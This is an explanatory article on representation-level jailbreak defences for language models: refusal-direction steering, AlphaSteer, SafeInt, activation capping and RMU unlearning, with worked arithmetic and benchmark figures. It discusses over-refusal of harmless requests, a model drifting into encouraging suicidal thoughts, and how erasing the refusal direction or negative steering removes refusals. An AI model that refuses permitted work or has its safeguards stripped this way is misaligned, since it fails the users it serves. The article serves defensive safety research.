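# Representation-level and causal-flow interventions as safety defences for large language models

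## What these defences change inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers mostly try to make such a model safe by training it on examples of good answers and filtering its input and output. Representation-level and causal-flow interventions instead change the computation between input and output. Representation-level methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and at each position in the text. Causal-flow methods change the paths information takes between layers or between pieces of text. Both aim to stop the model, during this computation, from producing harmful output or following instructions it should ignore.

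### One request, layer by layer

When a user asks "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a program, the model splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since all layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is fairly typical of small models, with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

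Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, makes two additions to the stream. The attention heads come first. A head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, collects a weighted mix of what their streams contain, and adds a transformed version of it to the current stream. At the word "process", one head might bring in information from "Python" and another from "kill", and the stream there can then represent stopping a program instead of hurting someone. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that treats each position separately. Its neurons each compute one number, high when the stream contains a particular pattern, and each neuron adds a fixed vector of its own in proportion to that number. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based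 Language Models*, slightly simplified:

x′ = x + (the sum of the head outputs)

x″ = x′ + n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here x is the stream at one position, the n's are neuron activations and the w's are the vectors that the neurons write.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole request. Whether the reply opens with "To" or "Sorry" therefore depends on the stream at that position.

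Because every component works by addition, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single component contributes. But later layers also depend on the output of earlier ones, so deleting a component removes its own term and changes many of the others.

### What refusal training leaves in place

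Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Preference learning then makes the answers that people prefer more probable, either through a separate reward model that scores each answer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, DPO). In both stages, the training signal depends on the text and doesn't specify what the activations should look like.

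This field rests on an objection to refusal training that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) make in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that refusal training produces internal states that lead to a refusal, but leaves the states that lead to harmful output reachable for anyone who gets past the refusal. In their tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with ordinary refusal training, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it and 84.9% when the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply. Adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data, often fails on attacks that the data did not include.

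Their remedy is to act on the representation behind the harmful output, which they take to be the same whatever attack elicits it. If different attacks reach harmful output through different internal states, a defence fitted to one set of states will miss the rest. The 84.9% figure shows that this model's refusals were shallow, but it doesn't prove that the remedy has to be internal, because better training on outputs might also deepen them.

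### Neuron, direction, region and pathway

Defences differ in what they act on. Suppose a layer has only three units, and a harmful request gives them the activations h = (2, 4, 1) at the last position.

A neuron-level defence targets individual neurons. If the second neuron is active mainly on harmful requests, the defence sets it to zero and h becomes (2, 0, 1). The usual concern is that one neuron takes part in several unrelated computations, so setting it to zero also removes it from the harmless ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found considerable overlap between the neurons most important for safety and those most important for helpfulness.

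A direction is a pattern across many units. Let v = (1, 1, 0) stand for harmful content. The product h·v = 2 + 4 = 6 measures how much of the pattern h contains. Steering by subtraction gives h − v = (1, 3, 1), which lowers the product to 4. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also use projection, which takes the pattern out altogether:

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v = (2, 4, 1) − 3 × (1, 1, 0) = (−1, 1, 1)

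The dot product with v is now zero, and the third number is unchanged because v's third entry is zero. Defences can also add a direction, most often one that represents refusal.

A region method changes an activation only if it lies outside a safe region. If an activation counts as safe when its first two numbers add up to at most 4 and its third is at most 2, then h is outside the region, and the nearest safe point is (1, 3, 1). Subtracting v gave the same result. But the region method leaves a milder activation such as (1, 2, 1) unchanged because it is already inside, whereas subtracting v turns it into (0, 1, 1). *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) learns flat boundaries like these from labelled examples. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows curved boundaries and computes a new correction at every token. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024),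 an earlier defence, uses a penalty to confine activations within a boundary.

A pathway runs through several layers. Suppose a layer's activations are normally (5, 1, 3) and become (2, 1, 3) when the second neuron of the previous layer is silenced. The drop from 5 to 2 shows that the first unit is downstream of that neuron. Some signal still reaches the unit by another route, since its activation did not fall to zero. A pathway defence would therefore damp this unit too, and continue through the layers that follow. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method works along these lines, attributes the failures of neuron-level defences to such remaining signals.

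Real layers have thousands of units, and researchers have to use data to find v, the safe region, and the units on a pathway.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers intervene in a model to find out which components matter. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero, to show what the model can no longer do without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that it is about a location. Zeroing a component that carries any of this information will affect the output, but the researcher cannot tell which missing information caused the change.

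Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, so that only a chosen difference varies. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the output of one MLP with the saved output, and measures the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Suppose this difference is +4 in an ordinary Colosseum run and −4 in an ordinary Louvre run. If the patch brings it to −2, it has produced three quarters of the full change, which shows that the MLP handles information about the landmark. If the difference stays at +4, the researcher moves on to the next layer.

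Chen and colleagues compare a safety-trained model with one that lacks the safety training, rather than using the natural pair of runs for refusal, a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. At every token, they run the safety-trained model, save the activations of selected neurons, and insert them into the other model, which then produces one token. They repeat this throughout the answer because testing only the next word would tell them little about whether the whole answer is safe.

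Copying a component's activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when a model has redundant components. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, breaking one has no visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that become active only when the usual head fails, and in one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A component that seems irrelevant under ablation may therefore still contribute to the behaviour, and a defence that disables it may achieve very little.

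Zero is also an unusual value for many activations. According to the documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, zero ablation can put a network into states it would not normally enter. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual state itself. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is a little better, and using a saved activation from a well-matched run is usually better still.

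### Changing the run, changing the weights, or only reading

A defence can act while the model runs. Steering adds or subtracts a vector during each pass without changing the weights (the numbers fixed in training). Operators, or anyone else who has the weights, can adjust its strength or switch it off.

The alternative is to retrain the model until its own weights produce the altered activations. Zou and colleagues (2023) used both approaches. Their strongest run-time vectors needed additional passes through the model for each request, so they also trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights, to reproduce the effect. Once merged into the model, the adapters add no computation per request. Circuit breakers also retrain the model, as does *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which builds the vector arithmetic of steering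 into the training objective.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations without changing them and estimates, for example, whether the answer being generated is harmful. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) distinguishes probes from steering, which writes to activations. A probe provides protection only if its alarm triggers an action, such as blocking the answer or generating a new one. Probing and steering can overlap in practice, because the boundary of a safe region is itself a classifier. Tran and colleagues use such a boundary both to detect an unsafe state and to calculate the correction.

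### Threats and measures

Four threats recur in this literature. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads as data, such as a web page or the output of a software tool. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

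The standard measure of protection is the attack success rate, the number of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour divided by the number tried. If 20 of 500 attack prompts draw a harmful answer, the rate is 4%; some papers report the complement, a defence success rate of 96%. Another language model now often judges which answers count as harmful. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey and test of causal methods, used GPT-4o. Counting rules also differ between papers. In part of the *SoK* study, a prompt counted as changed if removing any one of its tokens altered the outcome, which gives a higher figure than a single fixed removal would. For these reasons, rates from different papers are only roughly comparable, even when the model being attacked is the same.

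A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. An oversensitive model might refuse the question about the Python process, for example. Unmodified models also over-refuse. The three that Guan and colleagues used had an average over-refusal rate of 20.5% on XSTest, a common test for the problem. A defence's over-refusal rate therefore means little without the same model's rate before the defence. Researchers check for other damage with capability benchmarks, commonly MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for short programming tasks.

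### Where the approach came from

Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering" in an October 2023 paper. Much interpretability research at the time tried to explain networks from the bottom up, through neurons and circuits. Zou and colleagues proposed starting instead from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, an idea they took from a school of cognitive neuroscience that studies brains this way. Their paper brought together steering vectors and linear probes, which already existed, under the headings of reading and control.

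"Representation Engineering" reads a concept such as honesty by giving a model pairs of inputs that differ in that concept, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and taking the main direction in which the differences vary. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. To control the concept, the method adds the direction to the model's activations, subtracts it, or projects it out. The paper cautions that a representation good for reading may not be good for control, and researchers still disagree about this.

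In 2023, harmlessness was one of many applications of representation engineering. Circuit breakers made it the main one in 2024, and by February 2025 the field was large enough for two surveys, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). Some of the newest defences work with circuits again, which the 2023 paper had set aside.

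There are now five main views of where to intervene:

- add a refusal signal while the model runs;
- retrain the model so that harmful internal states no longer work;
- train it against deliberate disturbances to its activations and weights, so that safe behaviour holds under pressure;
- suppress the heads and pathways that carry harmful content;
- limit what untrusted text can influence, as in *Heads of Security* (2026), where learned gates can keep an attention head from reading a tool's output.

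Papers on these defences disagree about whether neurons, directions or pathways carry harmfulness, and whether locating a behaviour shows where to intervene. They also disagree about whether the protection survives new attacks and further training, and whether these defences improve on ordinary safety training and text filters.

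## Adding a refusal signal while the model runs

A model that complies with a jailbreak prompt usually refuses the same request when it is made plainly, so it still has the ability to refuse. Steering tries to restore that refusal by adding a vector that represents refusal to the residual stream, so that the reply opens with something like "I can't help with that".

The case for this approach is mostly practical. Steering needs little or no training. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) took 90 seconds to fit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while refusal training on the same amount of data took 20 minutes. Operators can adjust the strength, running the same model at a cautious setting for a homework service and a looser one for security researchers, or switch the defence off to restore the original model. Steering is also fast. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared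 its steering method with six defences that work on the text, and steering had the shortest running time per query because it adds no text for the model to read.

Easy adjustment also creates a risk. When Shen and colleagues set the strength below zero, the models became less safe than with no defence, so an operator has to protect that setting as carefully as the weights. Steering also requires access to activations, which a customer who only sends text to someone else's model does not have.

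### Finding the refusal direction

Most later work follows the method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes the steps. They run the model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions and save the residual stream at the last token of each. For each layer, they average each group and subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean to get one vector. Averaging cancels most of what is particular to any one prompt.

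Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 2), and two harmless ones have (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The means are (4, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 0), and their difference is (3, 0, 2).

In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

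However, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts reflects both what the prompt is about and what the model is going to do. Sheng and colleagues therefore compute their vector from only harmful prompts, using 720 in total. They subtract the mean activation of the prompts the model answered from the mean activation of those it refused. If the answered harmful prompts in the example average (1, 2, 2), the result is (4, 2, 2) − (1, 2, 2) = (3, 0, 0). The third number, which marks harmful content in this example, is now zero.

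Later work suggests that refusal is more complex than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes findings that families of directions can produce refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ geometrically. Steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so the differences may not matter much to a defender.

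### Why a fixed vector also moves harmless prompts

The simplest defence adds the same vector to every prompt:

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, r is the refusal vector and λ is the strength. In this example, r = (3, 0, 0), λ = 1, and the model refuses whenever the first number is at least 4.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak | (1, 3, 2), answered | (4, 3, 2), refused |
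| "How do I kill a Python process?" | (1.5, 2, 0), answered | (4.5, 2, 0), refused |
| "How do I wrap a present?" | (0.5, 1, 0), answered | (3.5, 1, 0), answered |

The vector stops the jailbreak, but it also blocks the harmless Python question. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the Python question starts closer to the threshold than the jailbreak, so any push strong enough to block the jailbreak also blocks the question. The question about wrapping a present still gets an answer, but its activation has moved just as far, and any later component that uses the activation's first number for another purpose now receives a wrong value.

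Both kinds of damage appear in the AlphaSteer experiments, which used seven types of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. With a fixed vector, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every attack, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still attempted 71.6% of XSTest, but it solved only 1 of 100 GSM8K problems, down from 96. The XSTest judge counted any direct attempt as an answer, right or wrong, so a model can score well there even if its replies are useless.

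The third number in the table above separates the jailbreak from both harmless prompts, but a fixed vector does not use it. Most of the remedies are designed to use this kind of information.

### Refined vectors and conditional steering

One remedy, called Surgical, keeps the fixed vector r but tries to remove the part that causes false refusals, such as a reaction to an alarming word in an innocent question. Roughly, if r were (3, 2, 0) and the part (0, 2, 0) came from false refusals, subtracting that part would leave (3, 0, 0). In tests by Sheng and colleagues, Surgical stopped 82.9% of attacks on Llama, but the model then answered only 62.0% of XSTest. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, it stopped only 34.3% of attacks, but the model answered more harmless prompts than before (87.6% against 82.0%). Surgical still adds the vector for every prompt, so the strength has to suit both harmful and harmless ones.

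Conditional steering keeps r fixed and changes λ. The best-known version, CAST (Conditional Activation Steering), computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a learned condition vector. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds the full refusal vector; otherwise λ is zero. This check is effectively a probe, and its accuracy limits how well the defence can work.

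In the AlphaSteer comparison, all three models scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks under CAST, although they still answered between 76% and 94% of XSTest. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the probe's condition values for Llama, most of the mathematics problems fell in the region that triggers refusal. These are a competitor's tests of CAST, and a better threshold might have prevented the failure. Still, an on-off switch can make a model refuse a whole subject by mistake, and a developer who tests only for over-refusal of alarming-sounding prompts won't notice.

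### Changing only a few of the numbers

Jailbreak Antidote limits the damage by editing less of the activation. Shen and colleagues collect activations from harmful and harmless prompts and take the direction in which they vary most, d. Most of d's entries turn out to be small. The method keeps only the largest 5% and sets the rest to zero with a mask m:

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries, and α is the strength. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, this changes about 205 of them.

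Shen and colleagues tested Jailbreak Antidote on nine models against ten kinds of attack. The share of attacks stopped rose from 61.4% to 100% on Llama-3-70B and from 62.7% to 93.9% on Qwen-2-72B. Some smaller models gained less, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 63.1% to 78.0%. A defence that paraphrases the prompt several times stopped 86.6% of attacks on that model, but it made answers to ordinary requests much worse. With Jailbreak Antidote, a grader preferred the steered model's answers to the original's close to 50% of the time in nearly every case, which indicates little change in quality.

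It is less clear that sparsity itself helps. When Shen and colleagues varied α, changing 5% of the entries gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and quality as changing all of them. At a fixed α, changing all the entries made answers much worse, which they take as evidence that safety information is sparse. But the full vector is also longer, so it makes a larger change at the same α. Editing a few entries is therefore enough, but it may not preserve answer quality much better than a smaller change to all of them. Protection weakened when fewer than about 1% of the entries were changed.

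The method's results also vary between studies. Shen and colleagues report that it stopped 78.1% of attacks on Gemma-2-9B. Sheng and colleagues, using different attacks and their own settings, found that it stopped about 30% on the same model.

### Learning the intervention

*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-made vector with a small trained component. The researchers first trained a simple classifier at each layer of four models to tell jailbreak prompts, plainly harmful prompts and harmless prompts apart. From about the tenth layer onwards, it was right more than 95% of the time. Although trained on only one type of jailbreak, it also recognised two others with more than 90% accuracy in most layers of three of the models. Wu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks occupy their own region of activation space, one that does not trigger refusal. SafeInt therefore moves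 their representations into the region of plainly harmful prompts, where the model already refuses.

The intervention takes place at layer 12, on the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

The matrix U projects the activation onto a few coordinates, W and b compute target values for them, and Uᵀ maps the difference back into the activation. If a jailbreak prompt has a value of 1 on a coordinate and the target is 4, the intervention adds 3 along that coordinate. If a harmless prompt has a value of 1 and the target is also 1, it adds nothing. The size of the change depends on the prompt, so nobody has to set it by hand.

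Training combines three losses. A classification loss trains the intervention to make later layers represent jailbreaks as harmful prompts. A contrastive loss moves the representations of jailbreaks towards those of harmful examples and away from those of harmless ones. A reconstruction loss penalises any change to the representations of prompts that are not jailbreaks. When Wu and colleagues left out the reconstruction loss, Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, dropped from 5.09 to 4.09 on a test of conversation quality, and the protection weakened.

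On Vicuna, SafeInt reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 0% for the type of jailbreak used in training, and from 84% to 8% for the hardest of the others. The conversation score fell only from 5.21 to 5.09. Attacks that Wu and colleagues optimised directly against the defended model succeeded at most 6% of the time. This evidence is limited because each test set had 50 prompts, so one prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points, and both defended models date from 2023. The utility tests measured the quality of ordinary answers, so they provide little evidence of how the defended models handle harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

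### Comparing a prompt with safe versions of itself

The methods described so far compare every prompt with a fixed standard. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate standard for each prompt by generating three safe variants that keep the topic but drop any request for harmful help. For a disguised request about malware, the variants might ask for an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why one should refuse, and a lawful alternative. The model processes the original prompt and the variants, and the system compares their activations.

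The comparison uses a safety direction, the average shift from harmful prompts to safe ones. If a prompt scores −0.2 along this direction and its variants score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the variants average 0.4 and the gap is 0.6. In the reference data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 95% of gaps are below about 0.42. A gap this large, combined with a negative score, triggers an intervention. The system also measures differences in angle and how widely the four activations are spread.

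For prompts that look malicious, the system makes the model refuse by pushing the activation along the safety direction or blending it with the average of the safe variants. It steers the model towards a harmless reading of borderline prompts, so that the model can still help.

The share of 2,416 jailbreak prompts that the model failed to block fell from 41.6% to 1.6%. Over-refusal also fell, from 30.3% to 22.1% of 2,925 harmless prompts, which is unusual for a defence. A fixed safety vector on the same model left 23.9% of attacks unblocked and raised over-refusal to 33.5%. Many unblocked replies were harmless or garbled, so Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 count the replies that gave real help with harm. That number fell from 620 to 21. The model still refused 47.8% of the hardest harmless prompts, the borderline requests in the OR-Bench-Hard benchmark, down from 65.4% without the defence.

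It is unclear how much of this comes from the activations. Only 18% of the test prompts matched an entry in the system's prepared bank of variants. For the rest, the system filled in fixed templates, chosen by keywords such as "malware" and "bomb". Separate rules check for signs of disguise and for conversations that escalate over several turns. Removing the variants raised the unblocked share to 30.3%, so the variants do matter, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated their effect from that of the templates and thresholds. The protection was also weaker against attacks designed to fool the detector, the strongest of which succeeded 15.6% of the time on Llama and 21.8% on Gemma. The process takes about 20% longer than ordinary generation.

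### AlphaSteer and the null space

AlphaSteer aims for a push that depends on the prompt, as SafeInt's does, but gets it from linear algebra instead of gradual training. Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed vector r with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δh should be zero for harmless prompts and r for harmful ones, so that harmful prompts get the same shift as under ordinary steering.

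The harmless side comes first. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and put them side by side in a matrix H_b. The null space of H_b consists of all directions at right angles to every one of these activations. A projection matrix P removes everything from an activation except the part that lies in the null space. If Δ has the form Δ̃P, then for a harmless activation h_b from the collection

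Δh_b = Δ̃(Ph_b) = Δ̃0 = 0

and this holds whatever Δ̃ is.

To find P, Sheng and colleagues compute the square matrix H_bH_bᵀ, which has the same null space as H_b but whose size does not grow with the number of prompts. They then find its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the harmless activations extend along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero form the columns of Û, and P = ÛÛᵀ. With real data this is an approximation, because they usually count the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. A harmless activation can therefore keep a small component in the approximate null space and get a small push.

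That leaves Δ̃ free to deal with the harmful prompts. The activations of 2,000 of them form the matrix H_m, and R holds one copy of r for each. The method then solves a regularised regression, choosing Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term is small when each harmful prompt gets a push close to r. The second keeps the matrix from growing too large in order to fit a few odd examples. A single formula gives the solution:

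Δ̃ = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

The raised plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also exists when the ordinary inverse does not.

The earlier example has just the structure that AlphaSteer needs. Every harmless activation had a zero in third place, so the null space is the third axis, and P turns (a, b, c) into (0, 0, c). The jailbreak (1, 3, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), and the regression must turn that into r = (3, 0, 0). Without regularisation, the solution adds 1.5 times the third number to the first number:

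| Prompt | Activation | Push at λ = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python question | (1.5, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 2, 0), answered |
| Typical jailbreak | (1, 3, 2) | (3, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 2), refused |
| Unusual jailbreak | (1, 2, 0.4) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (1.6, 2, 0.4), answered |

Regularisation weakens the push slightly. With this one jailbreak as training data and α = 1, the factor of 1.5 drops to 1.2, so the typical jailbreak gets 80% of the full push. With 2,000 similar examples and α = 10, the setting in the paper, the push is only about 0.1% weaker.

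The unusual jailbreak escapes because its activation lies almost entirely along the directions that harmless activations occupy. The null-space condition protects harmless prompts that resemble the collected ones, but it does not ensure that harmful prompts are refused. Raising λ to 5 would stop this jailbreak without affecting the Python question, but an unfamiliar harmless prompt, such as (2, 1, 1), would then get a push of 7.5, and the model would refuse it.

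### How AlphaSteer performs

The main tests covered three open models. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of attacks stopped, XSTest prompts answered, and GSM8K problems solved, in that order. The first percentage is an average recalculated from the paper's results for the seven attack types, because several of its printed averages do not match those results.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
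|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 / 92.4 / 81 | 20.6 / 97.2 / 96 | 24.7 / 82.0 / 79 |
| Fixed vector | 100 / 4.0 / 65 | 100 / 71.6 / 1 | 99.4 / 6.0 / 0 |
| Surgical | 82.9 / 62.0 / 80 | 80.3 / 72.0 / 66 | 34.3 / 87.6 / 68 |
| CAST | 83.1 / 90.0 / 0 | 67.3 / 93.6 / 0 | 73.0 / 76.4 / 0 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77.0 / 84.8 / 81 | 47.1 / 89.2 / 78 | 29.9 / 70.8 / 68 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.7 / 91.2 / 84 | 97.3 / 95.6 / 95 | 98.1 / 79.2 / 79 |

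AlphaSteer protects nearly as well as the fixed vector and lowers XSTest scores by at most three percentage points. Scores on harder mathematics changed by no more than two points. None of the seven attack types appeared in the training data, so the learned push carries over to new attacks. The lowest defence rate was 63%, on Llama, against requests written in cipher. That figure depends on the judge. On these prompts, the unmodified model's defence rate was 0% according to GPT-4o, which counted anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, and 100% according to a safety classifier from Meta.

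Preserving a model's ordinary abilities takes a lot of harmless data. When Sheng and colleagues used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of about 14,000, Llama's average over four utility tests fell from 67.3 to 52.9. The prompts don't have to cover every subject. Removing all the mathematics from the training data left Llama's GSM8K score at 84% and lowered Qwen's from 95% to 91%, apparently because the other harmless prompts spanned most of the same directions.

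The definition of the null space also trades safety against usefulness. If only the smallest 10% of eigenvalues are treated as zero, Llama keeps its abilities but stops only 81.9% of attacks. If 99% are treated as zero, it stops 98.9% of attacks, but its GSM8K score falls to 33%. Both results are good across a wide range between these settings, so 60% works well. Neither the fixed vector nor the refined ones had such a range.

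A further test is consistent with the weak push in the worked example. Against one automatic jailbreak generator, a strength of 0.1 was enough to stop 99% of attempts on Llama. Against one variant from a family of attacks that scramble the order of letters or words, the model stopped no attempts at 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at the default of 0.5. A strength slightly below the default can therefore be much less effective against attacks that look unlike the training data. When Sheng and colleagues let an attack optimise its prompts against the steered model for 200 steps, the defence stopped 95.5% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for the fixed vector and 57.5% for the unmodified model. This test covered one attack method on one model. The largest model in these experiments has 9 billion weights, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that writes out long chains of thought before answering.

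*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that also read images, where an attacker can hide the manipulation in the picture. Under the strongest image attack on MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate was 7.3% with this method and 37.3% with a defence that converts images to text. An earlier steering method had already reached 9.1%, so most of the improvement came from steering in general, and null-space projection added a little.

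### Steering character instead of refusal

Refusal is sometimes the wrong response. A person in distress may talk to a chatbot for an hour without making a harmful request, while the model gradually drifts from its usual behaviour and begins to encourage dangerous thoughts. The model should then return to behaving like a sensible assistant, which a refusal vector can't make it do.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that represents this manner. The researchers had several open models play many characters and averaged the activations for each character to get a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these vectors differ mainly in how closely the character resembles the model's default assistant. The Assistant Axis is again a difference in means, the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the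 other characters. Steering a model along this axis makes it more helpful and harmless, and steering it the other way makes it more likely to identify as someone else.

As a defence, the researchers use activation capping. Let v be the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ a threshold. If h·v is at least τ, nothing happens. If it is lower, then

h′ = h + (τ − h·v)v

With v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0), while (3, 1, 0) stays the same. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum on the activation's component along v, which keeps the model from drifting too far from the assistant. This makes it as much a region method as a steering method, and the region has a single flat boundary. It had a useful effect only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once.

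The threshold is the 25th percentile of 912,000 sample responses, some from the default assistant and some in character. This is close to the default assistant's average. Many ordinary responses probably fall a little below that average, so the cap is likely to shift them slightly too.

In one of the textbook's examples, Llama 3.3 70B talks with a simulated user who is emotionally distressed. As the conversation went on, the model's position on the axis fell and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, but capping mitigated this. Operators can also monitor the position, since movement away from the assistant end of the axis predicts harmful or bizarre behaviour and can warn them while the messages still look innocent.

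## Retraining so that harmful internal states no longer work

Anyone who can switch steering off can use the original model. Other defences retrain the model so that internal states that used to produce harmful answers no longer do.

### The case for acting on the harmful state

Circuit breakers rest on the assumption that a harmful answer has the same representation whatever attack elicited it. Zou and colleagues (2024) argue that, if this holds, a defender who disables that representation needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks. Harmful answers are easier to cover than attacks, because nobody can list in advance every role-play, translation or string of odd characters that might work as a jailbreak.

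They also argue that a defence has more chances to stop an attack on a language model than on an image classifier. An attacker only has to disturb a classifier's single output, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and the attacker has to keep it producing harmful text throughout. A defence that monitors for harmful states can interrupt at any point along the way.

Even if different attacks lead to the same internal states, the states behind answers about fraud and answers about weapons might have little in common. A defender would then need examples of both kinds of answer.

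### RMU, the forerunner

Circuit breakers developed from an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used RMU to try to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks, so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. They measured hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, but did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge.

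RMU picks one layer and a random direction u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. For each token of a hazardous text, it computes

L_forget = ‖h′ − cu‖²

Here h′ is the activation of the model in training, and c sets the length of the target vector. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 10, the target is (8, 6). An activation of (3, 4) has a loss of 5² + 2² = 29, and the loss falls to zero when the activation reaches the target. Activations on hazardous texts of every kind therefore end up near the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers process poorly. A second loss, ‖h′ − h‖², keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original model's activations h. Li, Pan and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub documents for the hazardous texts and Wikipedia articles for the ordinary ones.

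On the chat model Yi-34B, RMU lowered the score on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7% and on the security questions from 49.7% to 29.0%, where guessing would score 25%. The MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Li, Pan and colleagues also ran an automatic attack on one prompt from each subject. The attack broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the retrained model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

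RMU does some damage that the average MMLU score doesn't show. In tests on a smaller model, it also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing activations regardless of the features they carry, and proposes a more selective version.

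### Representation rerouting, step by step

Circuit breakers extend the idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. The main version, representation rerouting, starts with two sets of text.

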